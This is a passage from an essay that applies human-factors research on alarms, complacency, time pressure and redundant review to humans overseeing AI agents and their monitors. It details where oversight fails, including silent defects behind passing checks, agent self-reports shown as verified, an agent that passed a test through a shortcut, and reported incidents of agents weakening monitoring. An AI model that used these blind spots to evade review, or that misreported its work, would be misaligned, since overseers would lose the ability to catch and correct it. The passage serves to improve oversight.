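That last result probably explains the others. Controllers watch the aircraft continuously, so an alert often concerns something they already know about, and they can check it by glancing at the screen. The students in the gauge experiment had to stop and calculate. Someone reviewing an AI agent is in a worse position than either, because the alert is usually the first they hear of the agent's activity, and checking it means reading a transcript from the beginning. If being able to check quickly protects controllers, alerts that open at the suspicious action, with the relevant logs beside it, could give reviewers some of the same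 protection.

The comparison covers only five facilities, and an average of 47% false alerts is far better than most AI monitors could manage at a low base rate. Other studies of en-route control reported a higher share of unhelpful alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts were a nuisance, as were 91% of the warnings that an aircraft was too low. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. The paper includes a survey of 26 controllers about how such alarms affected them, but their opinions don't show whether they would have responded to the other two in time. The 2009 study doesn't show that controllers, let alone engineers,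 would stay responsive when 99% of alerts are false.

### Complacency and rare problems

People learn to doubt a monitor that raises false alarms, but they may stop checking one that seldom errs, which researchers call complacency. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on this. Participants in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. They had to step in when the system failed to deal with one.

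The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for the others. Participants caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. Other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, caught nearly all the failures in both conditions.

Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having something else to do. People with several jobs moved their attention away from the one that seemed taken care of, and they had no reason to move it back while the machine behaved consistently. An engineer who supervises a training run while answering its alerts faces a similar risk, more so than a reviewer with no other duties. The finding doesn't justify making a monitor erratic on purpose, since an erratic monitor also misses more. Planned practice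 with failures may keep people alert with fewer drawbacks.

Even someone who is looking carefully can miss a problem because it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The images were no harder, but people who seldom found anything stopped searching sooner.

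Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) write in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* that naval operators who search sonar images for mines and other threats may go through an entire data set without encountering one. For an oversight team, the base rate that matters is the share of real problems among the cases a person reads. A second filter that raises this share from under 1% to over a quarter saves time. If people also miss problems more often in transcripts when those problems are rare, the filter may also help reviewers recognise the real problems that remain.

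It is uncertain whether findings from image searches apply to reviewing AI transcripts. A person searching an image only has to spot the target, while a reviewer has to understand what an agent was doing and why. But both have to decide when to stop looking, and a long run of harmless transcripts seems likely to make reviewers stop earlier.

### Time pressure

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, studied how people search when they have to stop early. They asked 45 novices to find guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a weapon. Participants had either 5 or 10 seconds to search each image, which they uncovered piece by piece by moving a small window over it. For half the session, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether it had found a weapon.

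People judged 90.4% of images correctly with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5 seconds. Most of the extra errors were misses. The share of weapons missed rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the share of harmless bags wrongly reported rose by 4.0. Sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96, so having less time made people worse at distinguishing bags with weapons from harmless ones. They also needed more evidence before reporting a weapon when they had less time.

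Some of these misses may have been timeouts rather than judgments, because the experiment recorded "no weapon" when time ran out, and people with 5 seconds presumably ran out more often. Oversight teams also have to choose a default for unanswered alerts. OpenAI's planned automatic pause treats an unanswered critical alert as dangerous. If old alerts instead expire from the queue, they are treated as harmless, and under time pressure that default alone will turn unfinished reviews into misses.

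Time pressure also affected where people found weapons. In each half of the session, 70% of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. People found weapons equally often wherever they were when they had 10 seconds to search, but with 5 seconds their detection rate was 4.8 percentage points higher when the weapon was in its usual place. A hurried reviewer who goes straight to the part of a transcript where trouble usually appears might similarly be good at catching familiar misbehaviour and bad at catching anything new.

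Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people followed the aid more when they were short of time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, did find this. Their 129 participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether both photographs showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. ("Reliance" in the title means following the system's answer, whichever way it goes, so it covers both of Meyer's terms.)

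Participants changed their decision on 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second view and on 14.8% after a 10-second view. Part of the increase arose because their first answers were worse after the shorter view, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. The system's advice raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9% overall and helped most when time was shortest. But people with the system did worse than the system alone at every viewing time, because they overruled some of its correct answers and accepted some of its mistakes.

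The most important result for oversight is how people responded when the system was wrong, but this was also the result the experiment was least able to measure. Some people who had first answered correctly changed to the wrong answer. Accuracy on the pairs the system got wrong fell by 44% of its initial level after a 2-second view, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10 seconds. The difference between viewing times was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment would probably have missed a moderate effect. It therefore gives no good evidence on whether hurried people accept more errors.

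People switched to the system's answer mostly when they were unsure of their own. Those who had called their first answer a guess switched on 30% of pairs when the system was right and on 33% when it was wrong. Those who had felt definite switched on 6.7% in both cases. The faces had disappeared by the time the system's answer appeared, so unsure participants couldn't look again. A reviewer can reopen a transcript, which is a good reason to think that AI oversight could do better if the reviewer has time to do so.

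The two experiments probably produced different results because the aids differed. In the luggage test, people working alone were right 88.3% of the time and the aid only 85%, so they had little to gain from following it, and their accuracy with the aid was slightly lower, at 86.3%. The facial recognition system was much more accurate than its users. Time pressure may make people rely more on a machine mainly when they have reason to think it is more reliable than their own judgment. An engineer with a few minutes to assess an AI-written summary of a transcript that runs to hundreds of pages is in roughly that position.

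Neither experiment involved professionals, and both measured time in seconds. They show that people miss more when they have less time to look, which ought to hold for transcripts too, but not how much accuracy an oversight team loses if it has 10 minutes for a case instead of 30.

### Workload and fatigue

A person can also be overloaded when no single decision has a deadline. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied 204 students who ran a simulated air traffic sector for three half-hour sessions. Automation handled 24 of the 30 conflicts between aircraft, and the students had to notice and resolve the 6 it missed. The automation resolved conflicts on its own for half of the students, while for the others it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the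 decision to them.

Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student rated their workload one point above their own average, the odds of resolving the next missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. A student who usually resolved 80% of missed conflicts would then resolve about 70%. With one extra point of fatigue, the odds were lower by a factor of 1.40.

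Students were more likely to miss a conflict when they had been busier than their own average a few minutes earlier. Those who reported a high workload throughout did no worse overall than those who reported a low one. A team lead who wanted to use this would therefore need to compare a reviewer's load with that reviewer's normal day, and a fixed limit for everyone might be less useful.

When students trusted the automation more than they normally did, they were more likely to catch what it missed, with odds 1.36 times higher. This is hard to square with the usual account of complacency. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may reflect a better sense of when the automation would work. As expected, students with a higher degree of automation, which acted on its own, took about 12 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, although they resolved about as many.

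The study did not assign students to high or low workload, so something else, such as a confusing patch of traffic, could have both raised the workload ratings and caused the missed conflicts. A more serious problem is that the same group's earlier findings did not replicate in 2025. The earlier experiment had found that rising trust slowed people down, that rising fatigue sped some of them up and that workload made no difference. The link between overload and missed events is plausible and fits the older complacency experiment, but the exact figures may not replicate either.

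The naval study by Smith and colleagues tested how fatigue affects trained military personnel. Thirty-six participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours and searched sonar images in four sessions, three with software that highlighted possible threats. Their detection accuracy held steady across the three assisted sessions, but their trust in the software fell and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. They completed the only unassisted session while they were fresh, so the study can't show how much the software contributed to their steady accuracy.

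Navy commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate a possible threat. An oversight team uses a reviewer's confidence in much the same way to decide whether to escalate. A tired reviewer who feels fairly sure that an alert is harmless may be right as often as when rested, but that confidence is less useful to a colleague deciding whether to check.

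## What reviewers overlook when a report is incomplete

A reviewer who doubts an alert can check it, for example by looking in the logs to see whether the agent deleted files. But if the agent did delete files and the report leaves this out, the reviewer would look in the logs only if they already suspected a deletion.

Unlike false alarms, missing events don't remind reviewers that the monitor makes mistakes. A report that omits half the events is shorter and easier to read than a full one, and it may look more reassuring.

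The absence of a flag is also less reassuring when the monitor never examined the activity. In the running example of 100,000 transcripts a day, a transcript the monitor never examined is about ten times as likely to contain a problem as one it examined and passed.

### Defects behind a passing check

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to oversee a coding agent while it wrote six short Python functions. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. Before handing over each function, they had to get it to pass automated checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

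For each participant, the agent wrote two correct functions, two with a defect that made the checks fail, and two with a silent defect that the checks did not catch. With a silent defect, the passing result was a true but incomplete report, because it did not show which requirements nobody had tested.

| Task | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
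| Merge overlapping classes in a timetable | Also merged classes that were only back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Find each machine's current status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put waiting-list requests in order | Kept a member's first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
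| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, but average confidence that the code met every requirement stayed between 3.83 and 4.50. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

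In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants checked the code beyond the compulsory test. In 23 attempts the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, participants examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those attempts produced evidence that exposed the defect.

The billing task shows how specific the evidence had to be. The code ignored refunds, so a test with a cancelled charge would still give the correct result. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero but wouldn't be.

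In 34 of the 43 failures Dissanayake and colleagues counted, participants didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the silent defect. The paper concludes that participants never produced this evidence, but in the other nine failures they had it and either didn't recognise what it meant (five attempts) or couldn't fix the defect (four). Producing the evidence still made a great difference. Participants who produced it fixed 26 of 35 defects, and those who didn't fixed 2 of 36. Some of this gap probably reflects skill, since beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

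Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, although they must have spent part of the extra time on the repair. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also more informative than their confidence. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, thoroughness ratings were 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, because some people rate themselves generously whatever they do. A team lead might therefore learn more by asking reviewers whether they checked a case more or less carefully than usual than by asking how sure they are.

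After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. Their success with silent defects then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but more of them recognised the defect when they checked. Practice may explain part of the improvement. An obvious failure may also make people more careful, but only for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it needs repeating.

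These were short exercises, and at least one participant admitted to trying less hard because the stakes felt low. Professional reviewers might do better. But participants had a complete list of requirements, and a third of their tasks contained a silent defect. Someone reviewing a long agent transcript rarely has such a list and almost never has such a high chance of finding something.

### Clearer displays of an agent's work

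If reviewers miss what a report leaves out, a better report might help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design one through three studies, each with 12 employees of the same large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps as it works, with summaries and screenshots.

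In the first study, participants used the existing display. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

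The second study compared three types of summary of an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a specification listing what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which could explain the differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can make a sensible plan easy to see without revealing a mistake in one of its steps.

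For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Each item linked to the relevant step or screenshot. Participants judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the rest.

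Participants took 230 seconds on average to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display therefore did not help them catch more errors, and the gain in accuracy came from rejecting two fewer good answers.

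It did make people more confident when they missed errors, raising their average confidence in those judgments from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. All of these estimates are rough because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on finding errors includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the new display's content by hand but based it on the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. An oversight team would have the same problem with any summary based on what an agent wrote about itself. The layout can make a false claim quicker to find, but it can also make the claim look already verified.

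Participants asked which sources the agent had ignored, what it had searched for without success and what other choices it could have made. In the second study, one participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent seemed unable to find. In the third study, another could check individual facts but could not tell whether the agent's search was complete.

### Right answers from the wrong method

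A report can also omit how the agent reached its result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The fieldwork was done for the research institute Data & Society. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group.

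The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had done the work. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer, and the file would have looked just as tidy.

The lead researcher described another error that is even harder to see. Python numbers the frames of a video from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label ends up on the wrong frame, but the code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

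To guard against errors like these, the researcher compares the agent's graphs with something he knows independently. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their traces should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, there is an error earlier in the analysis. This check catches larger mistakes in seconds, but it would miss a shift of one frame because the traces would still alternate. AI oversight teams can similarly compare a monitor's report with network logs.

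Reviewers can seldom read everything. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The relevant records are also often scattered across plans, action logs and the agents' memory. A reviewer who has no time to read a complete record is about as badly informed as one who gets a summary with gaps. These cases come from one laboratory and don't show how common such errors are, but they show that a reviewer checking the final output would have missed them.

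### The alarm that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread to eight American states and Canada. It left 50 million people without electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The official US-Canadian task force found that the blackout was largely preventable. It also found that an alarm had failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, so operators did not know they were losing high-voltage lines.

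The alarm software stopped at 14:14, and the operators received no new alarms after that. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by NERC, which set reliability standards for the grid, found that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the software. They took the silence to mean that all was well, which is reliance in the sense used earlier.

The Harding-Chamberlin line failed at 15:05, the Hanna-Juniper line at 15:32 and the Star-South Canton line at 15:41, each after touching a tree. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's operators did not understand what was happening until about 15:45. Before then, neighbouring grid operators and customers had phoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's screens showed none, and its operators didn't realise how wrong their picture of the system was.

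When someone calls to report a fault and no alarm has sounded, the call is also evidence that the alarm system may have stopped working. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system has stopped, and that a working system misses 1 fault in 100. After one confirmed fault without an alarm, the chance that the system has stopped rises to about 9%. After a second, it rises to about 91%, provided that a working system's misses are independent of each other. An unconfirmed call is weaker evidence, but testing an alarm takes so little effort that even one such call is a good reason to run a test.

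The outside organisations had incomplete information too. MISO, the regional grid coordinator, received data showing that circuit breakers on the Harding-Chamberlin line had opened, but its software did not link this to the loss of the line. The line wasn't among the key locations that MISO watched, and its staff learned of the failure only when they read the breaker log that evening. One of MISO's monitoring tools kept calculating as if the line were in service. At 15:36, MISO phoned FirstEnergy to warn that another line would overload if Hanna-Juniper failed, but Hanna-Juniper had already failed four minutes earlier.

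Two neighbouring operators noticed that Star-South Canton was overloaded and began arranging to cut power transfers across the region. They didn't know about Hanna-Juniper either, and investigators later calculated that the cuts would have made little difference. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the task force's final report concluded that FirstEnergy cutting off some customers around Cleveland could have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do this, but they saw nothing on their screens that showed a need to.

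AI monitoring can also fail this way. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents that had weakened parts of its internal monitoring.

### What a report needs to include

To judge a report that shows no problems, a reviewer needs to know what it covers, what it leaves out, how old its information is and whether the monitor is still working.

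To measure coverage, reviewers need to know how much activity took place and how much of it the monitor examined. Without both numbers, "no alerts" means little. The total should come from a system that neither the agent nor the monitor controls, such as the platform that runs the agents. If the platform counts 100,000 transcripts and the monitor examined 90,000, reviewers can look for the other 10,000.

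A report should also list its gaps, such as requirements that nobody tested, logs that were unavailable and searches that found nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could point out untested requirements, but they haven't tried it. The yellow question marks in the redesigned display showed some of the gaps, but participants still missed as many errors as before. So listing the gaps is probably not enough unless somebody has to investigate them before closing the case.

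A report is only as current as the newest activity it covers, which may be much older than the time printed at the top. MISO's tool was still producing new results that afternoon from outdated information about the grid. A summary written at 15:30 from logs that end at 15:00 gives no information about the last half hour.

Reviewers can't easily tell from the alerts alone whether the monitor is working, and filtering out false alarms makes this harder because it lengthens the normal gaps between alerts. If alerts arrive independently at an average rate of *r* an hour, the chance that a working monitor stays silent for *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). A team that receives 1,009 alerts a day should become suspicious after about seven minutes of silence, because a working monitor would produce a gap that long only 1% of the time. With only the 28 alerts a day that remain after a second filter, the team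 would have to wait about four hours for equally strong evidence. Real alerts tend to come in bursts, which makes long gaps more common and silence even harder to interpret.

A regular automatic signal from the monitor, often called a heartbeat, shows only that the program is running. A planted test case is a stronger check because it has to pass through the monitor and the filters and appear on a reviewer's screen. If it doesn't appear, the warning has to reach the team by a separate route, because a broken alert system may fail to deliver it.

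## Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Organisations that worry about missed problems often have two people check the same case. If each reviewer catches 70% of real problems and their misses are unrelated, both miss 30% × 30% = 9%, so the pair catches 91%. Pairs rarely do this well. Reviewers may put in less effort when they know somebody else is checking, and the same misleading evidence may cause both to miss the same problem.

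Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 70% of problems, but sharing the work lowers each reviewer's detection rate to 50%. The pair catches 75% of problems if their misses are independent. If they miss exactly the same problems, they catch only 50%, which is less than one reviewer would catch alone.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer catches a share p of problems, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then

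pair detection = 1 − (1 − p)² − ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each catch 50% of problems and their misses are independent, together they catch 75%. A correlation of 0.2 between their misses lowers this to 70%, so the second reviewer adds 20 percentage points instead of 25.

These figures also apply only if either reviewer can escalate a case alone. If both have to agree, two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of problems will escalate only 49% of them. But letting either one escalate produces more false alarms. If each wrongly escalates 5% of harmless cases, the pair wrongly escalates nearly 10%.

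### Shared responsibility and shared evidence

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task as part of a group than alone. In the classic experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope and clapped more quietly when others joined in. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) summarises when loafing is most likely: when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner performs well, and when the partners' contributions duplicate each other.

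A second reviewer of AI alerts could easily be in all three situations. Their partner will nearly always seem to perform well, because even someone who closes every alert unread is nearly always right. The second reviewer could work with someone like that for weeks before seeing a reason to check their decisions more carefully.

Two reviewers can miss the same problems even when both work as hard as they can. Suppose they read the same summary, which omits the crucial evidence in 30% of harmful cases, and they recognise every problem it shows. Each reviewer catches 70% of harmful cases, and together they still catch 70% because they miss the same ones.

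Reviewers also tend to miss the same problems when some problems are harder to see than others. In an earlier example, reviewers recognised 90% of blatant problems and 50% of subtle ones. If the two types are equally common, each reviewer catches 70% overall. Two such reviewers working independently catch 99% of the blatant problems and 75% of the subtle ones, which averages 87%. They would catch 91% if each had a 70% chance of catching every problem. Most of the problems they both miss are subtle.

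### Crews and individuals in a simulated cockpit

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether two people are better than one at catching an automated system's mistakes. The experiment involved 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Skitka gives the details in a report to NASA, *Automation*.

The person in the pilot's role tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. An automated aid announced these events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events, and six other times it gave a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew the aid could be wrong and the instruments were always right. In the pairs, both people were responsible for watching the instruments, but the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems.

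On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If two people had each missed 1.85 events independently, the pair would have missed only about 0.6.

The experiment can't show why the second person didn't help, because Skitka's team did not record how often each person checked the instruments. The co-pilots may have loafed, or the multiplication task may have kept them busy. Both crew members also saw the same recommendation from the aid, so automation bias could have led them to the same mistake.

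According to Cymek, Mosier and colleagues' *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001) also found no advantage for two-person crews in detecting autopilot failures. This is probably the companion study with pilots that Skitka's report mentions. If so, it is weaker evidence, because that study had no equivalent group of pilots working alone.

### Counting checks in a simulated chemical plant

Later experiments simulated the control room of a chemical plant and recorded every check participants made. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) found that people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automation checked it less and were more likely to overlook its failures. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that the study did not compare a pair's combined checks with one person's.

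An experiment published in 2016 had 36 participants order chemicals, change coolant and monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings. Some participants did everything alone. Others shared the monitoring with a partner and knew that the researchers would evaluate only the pair's result.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner each checked 85. Counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked, pairs covered 125. This was 13 more than people working alone checked, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was small, though, and could have missed a modest benefit.

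The pairs covered less than two independent reviewers would have because each partner checked less often, not because they wasted effort checking the same diagnoses. Two people who each checked as often as the solo participants, and chose independently which diagnoses to check, would have covered about 137. Two people who each checked 85 would have covered about 119 by chance, slightly fewer than the pairs did. The automation never made a mistake in this experiment, so the experiment measured only how often people checked, not whether they would have noticed a fault.

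People working alone also checked slightly more as the 48-minute session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less. Nobody knows whether that gap would keep widening over a full shift.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who shared the monitoring with a partner and did not expect individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when combined, the pairs' results were no better than one person's.

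If adding a second reviewer lowers each person's catch rate by 25%, the second reviewer helps only if one person alone would catch fewer than about 89% of failures, assuming the two work independently. Two reviewers who would each catch 95% alone catch 71% each after the loss and 92% together. Two who would each catch 70% alone catch 52.5% each after the loss and 77% together. Most silent defects in the earlier coding experiment went unfixed, so reviewing an agent's work may well be difficult enough for a second person to help, provided the two don't miss the same things.

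Adding still more people could make the group less reliable. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Two or three people still do better than one, but larger crews eventually do worse. If each added person lowers everyone's individual catch rate by 15 percentage points, reviewers who would catch 70% alone catch 80% as a pair, 78% as a group of three and 68% as a group of four.

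### Whether the second reviewer sees the first result

Partners in the chemical-plant experiments worked at the same time, but reviewers of AI alerts are more likely to work in sequence, with the second opening a case the first has already judged. The review is blinded if the second reviewer can't see the first one's judgment.

Cymek's 2024 paper reports two experiments on sequential review. Participants searched 320 noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only 10% of the images contained an E. The images were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so Cymek could measure how much of each image they inspected and for how long. A coloured frame warned them if they were taking too long.

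The 60 participants in the blinded experiment worked alone or believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Their computers weren't actually connected, and Cymek combined the pairs' results afterwards. There was no sign of loafing, as inspectors in all three groups spent similar amounts of time and covered 87% to 89% of each image. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets, first inspectors 50% and second inspectors 46%, though these differences were not statistically significant. Together, the pairs found 71%, so they got the full benefit expected from two independent solo inspectors, who would have found about 64%. The pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 across the 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

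In the nonblinded experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner. Cymek had actually scripted the marks to imitate an excellent inspector who suddenly lapsed. The marks correctly identified every target in the first three quarters of the session and none in the last.

| Inspector | Seconds per image | Area inspected | Targets found in the last quarter | False alarms in 320 images |
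|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 | 89% | 36% | 1.6 |
| First of two | 8.9 | 91% | 44% | 3.8 |
| Second of two | 7.0 | 87% | 34% | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 16.0 | 98% | 67% | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone, so this wasn't loafing in the strict sense. Part of the gap may be because first inspectors worked harder when they knew somebody would see their marks. Second inspectors also raised far fewer false alarms than either of the other groups, perhaps because they wanted stronger evidence before adding a mark their partner had not made.

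Blinding therefore changed what individuals did but made little difference to how many targets the pair found. In the last quarter, blinded pairs found 70% of targets and nonblinded pairs found 67%. Because the two figures come from separate experiments, a gap that small is little evidence of a real difference.

But the nonblinded result probably overstates how well open review works. The marks stopped completely in the last quarter, which was a clue that something had changed, and second inspectors covered slightly more of each image then. A reviewer who reads a colleague's plausible explanation of why a case is harmless gets no such clue. The scripted marks also contained no false alarms, so the experiment couldn't test whether a second inspector would remove one.

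Seeing a partner's results did more harm when people had other work. Cymek describes two earlier experiments with Manzey (2022) in which participants checked the quality of chemicals alongside two other tasks. Second inspectors who could see a highly reliable partner's results checked much less than people working alone, while those who could not see them did not. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments. An engineer who reviews alerts between other jobs is more like these participants than like people who only had images to search.

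A second reviewer seems to add less than expected partly because the first is reliable. In a study of document checking that Cymek cites, people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had checked first, but not when the earlier checker was less reliable.

Cymek cites several studies with mixed results from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists often read the same X-rays. Some found that the second reader slightly improved detection, while others found no gain or many more false alarms. A Dutch comparison found that blinded reading, in which the second reader doesn't see the first reader's assessment, detected marginally more cancers than open reading, with slightly more false alarms.

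### A machine as the first reviewer

Anyone who reads a transcript after an automated monitor is in effect a second reviewer. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects, some alone and some after a robot that had supposedly inspected the boards first. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session, then missed five in the last quarter. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot.

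Both groups spent the same time on each board and inspected nearly all of it, and both said they had tried hard and felt responsible. The students with the robot may have looked at the defects without taking them in. The evidence isn't strong, because the sample was small and the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. But if this explanation is right, a manager can't judge whether a reviewer was paying attention by the time spent on a case or by how much of a transcript the reviewer scrolled through.

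### Which remedies have evidence

Individual feedback has the clearest experimental support. In the 2018 experiments, people who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to change their behaviour. An oversight team would find this harder to arrange because nobody learns about most real misses, but planted test cases would provide known answers to score each reviewer against.

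Researchers have also tested having people make their own judgement before seeing their partner's, with less consistent results. This prevented loafing when people had several tasks, but barely changed the pairs' results when they had only one. It is still sensible for a busy team to have the second reviewer record a judgement before opening the first reviewer's verdict, after which the two can discuss any disagreement. This does not prevent errors that come from a summary both reviewers read.

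The evidence that naming a responsible person helps is weak. Mosier, Skitka and Heers held some airline pilots accountable in a simulator and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

None of these experiments gave the two partners different evidence, so the case for doing that rests on arithmetic. If both reviewers read the summary that omits the crucial evidence in 30% of harmful cases, the second adds nothing. A second reviewer who works from network logs, and recognises only half of all problems in them, would raise the pair's detection rate from 70% to 85%, as long as that reviewer does equally well when the summary omits the evidence. A weaker reviewer with separate evidence can therefore be more useful than a stronger one with the same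 evidence. Separate evidence might also reduce loafing, because neither person's work duplicates the other's. However, someone who sees only logs may not know what the agent had permission to do.

All of these remedies take time that the team could spend on other alerts. The team in the earlier example can do 300 reviews a day but receives 1,009 alerts, 9 of them real. If one person reads each of 300 randomly chosen alerts and recognises 70% of real problems, the team finds about 1.9 problems a day. If two people independently read each of 150 randomly chosen alerts, the team finds about 1.2. Once a second filter has cut the queue to 28 alerts, about 8 of them real, the team can read every alert twice, and double review would raise the number of problems found from 5.6 a day to 7.3.

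## How communication within a team changes under pressure

Giving reviewers different evidence helps only if they tell each other what they found. Suppose three people are investigating an alert about an AI agent. One has read the transcript and knows the agent asked for a password its task didn't require. Another has the file records, which show the agent packing several folders into one archive. The third has the network log, which shows a connection to an address nobody recognises. Each clue has a plausible innocent explanation, but together they look like data theft.

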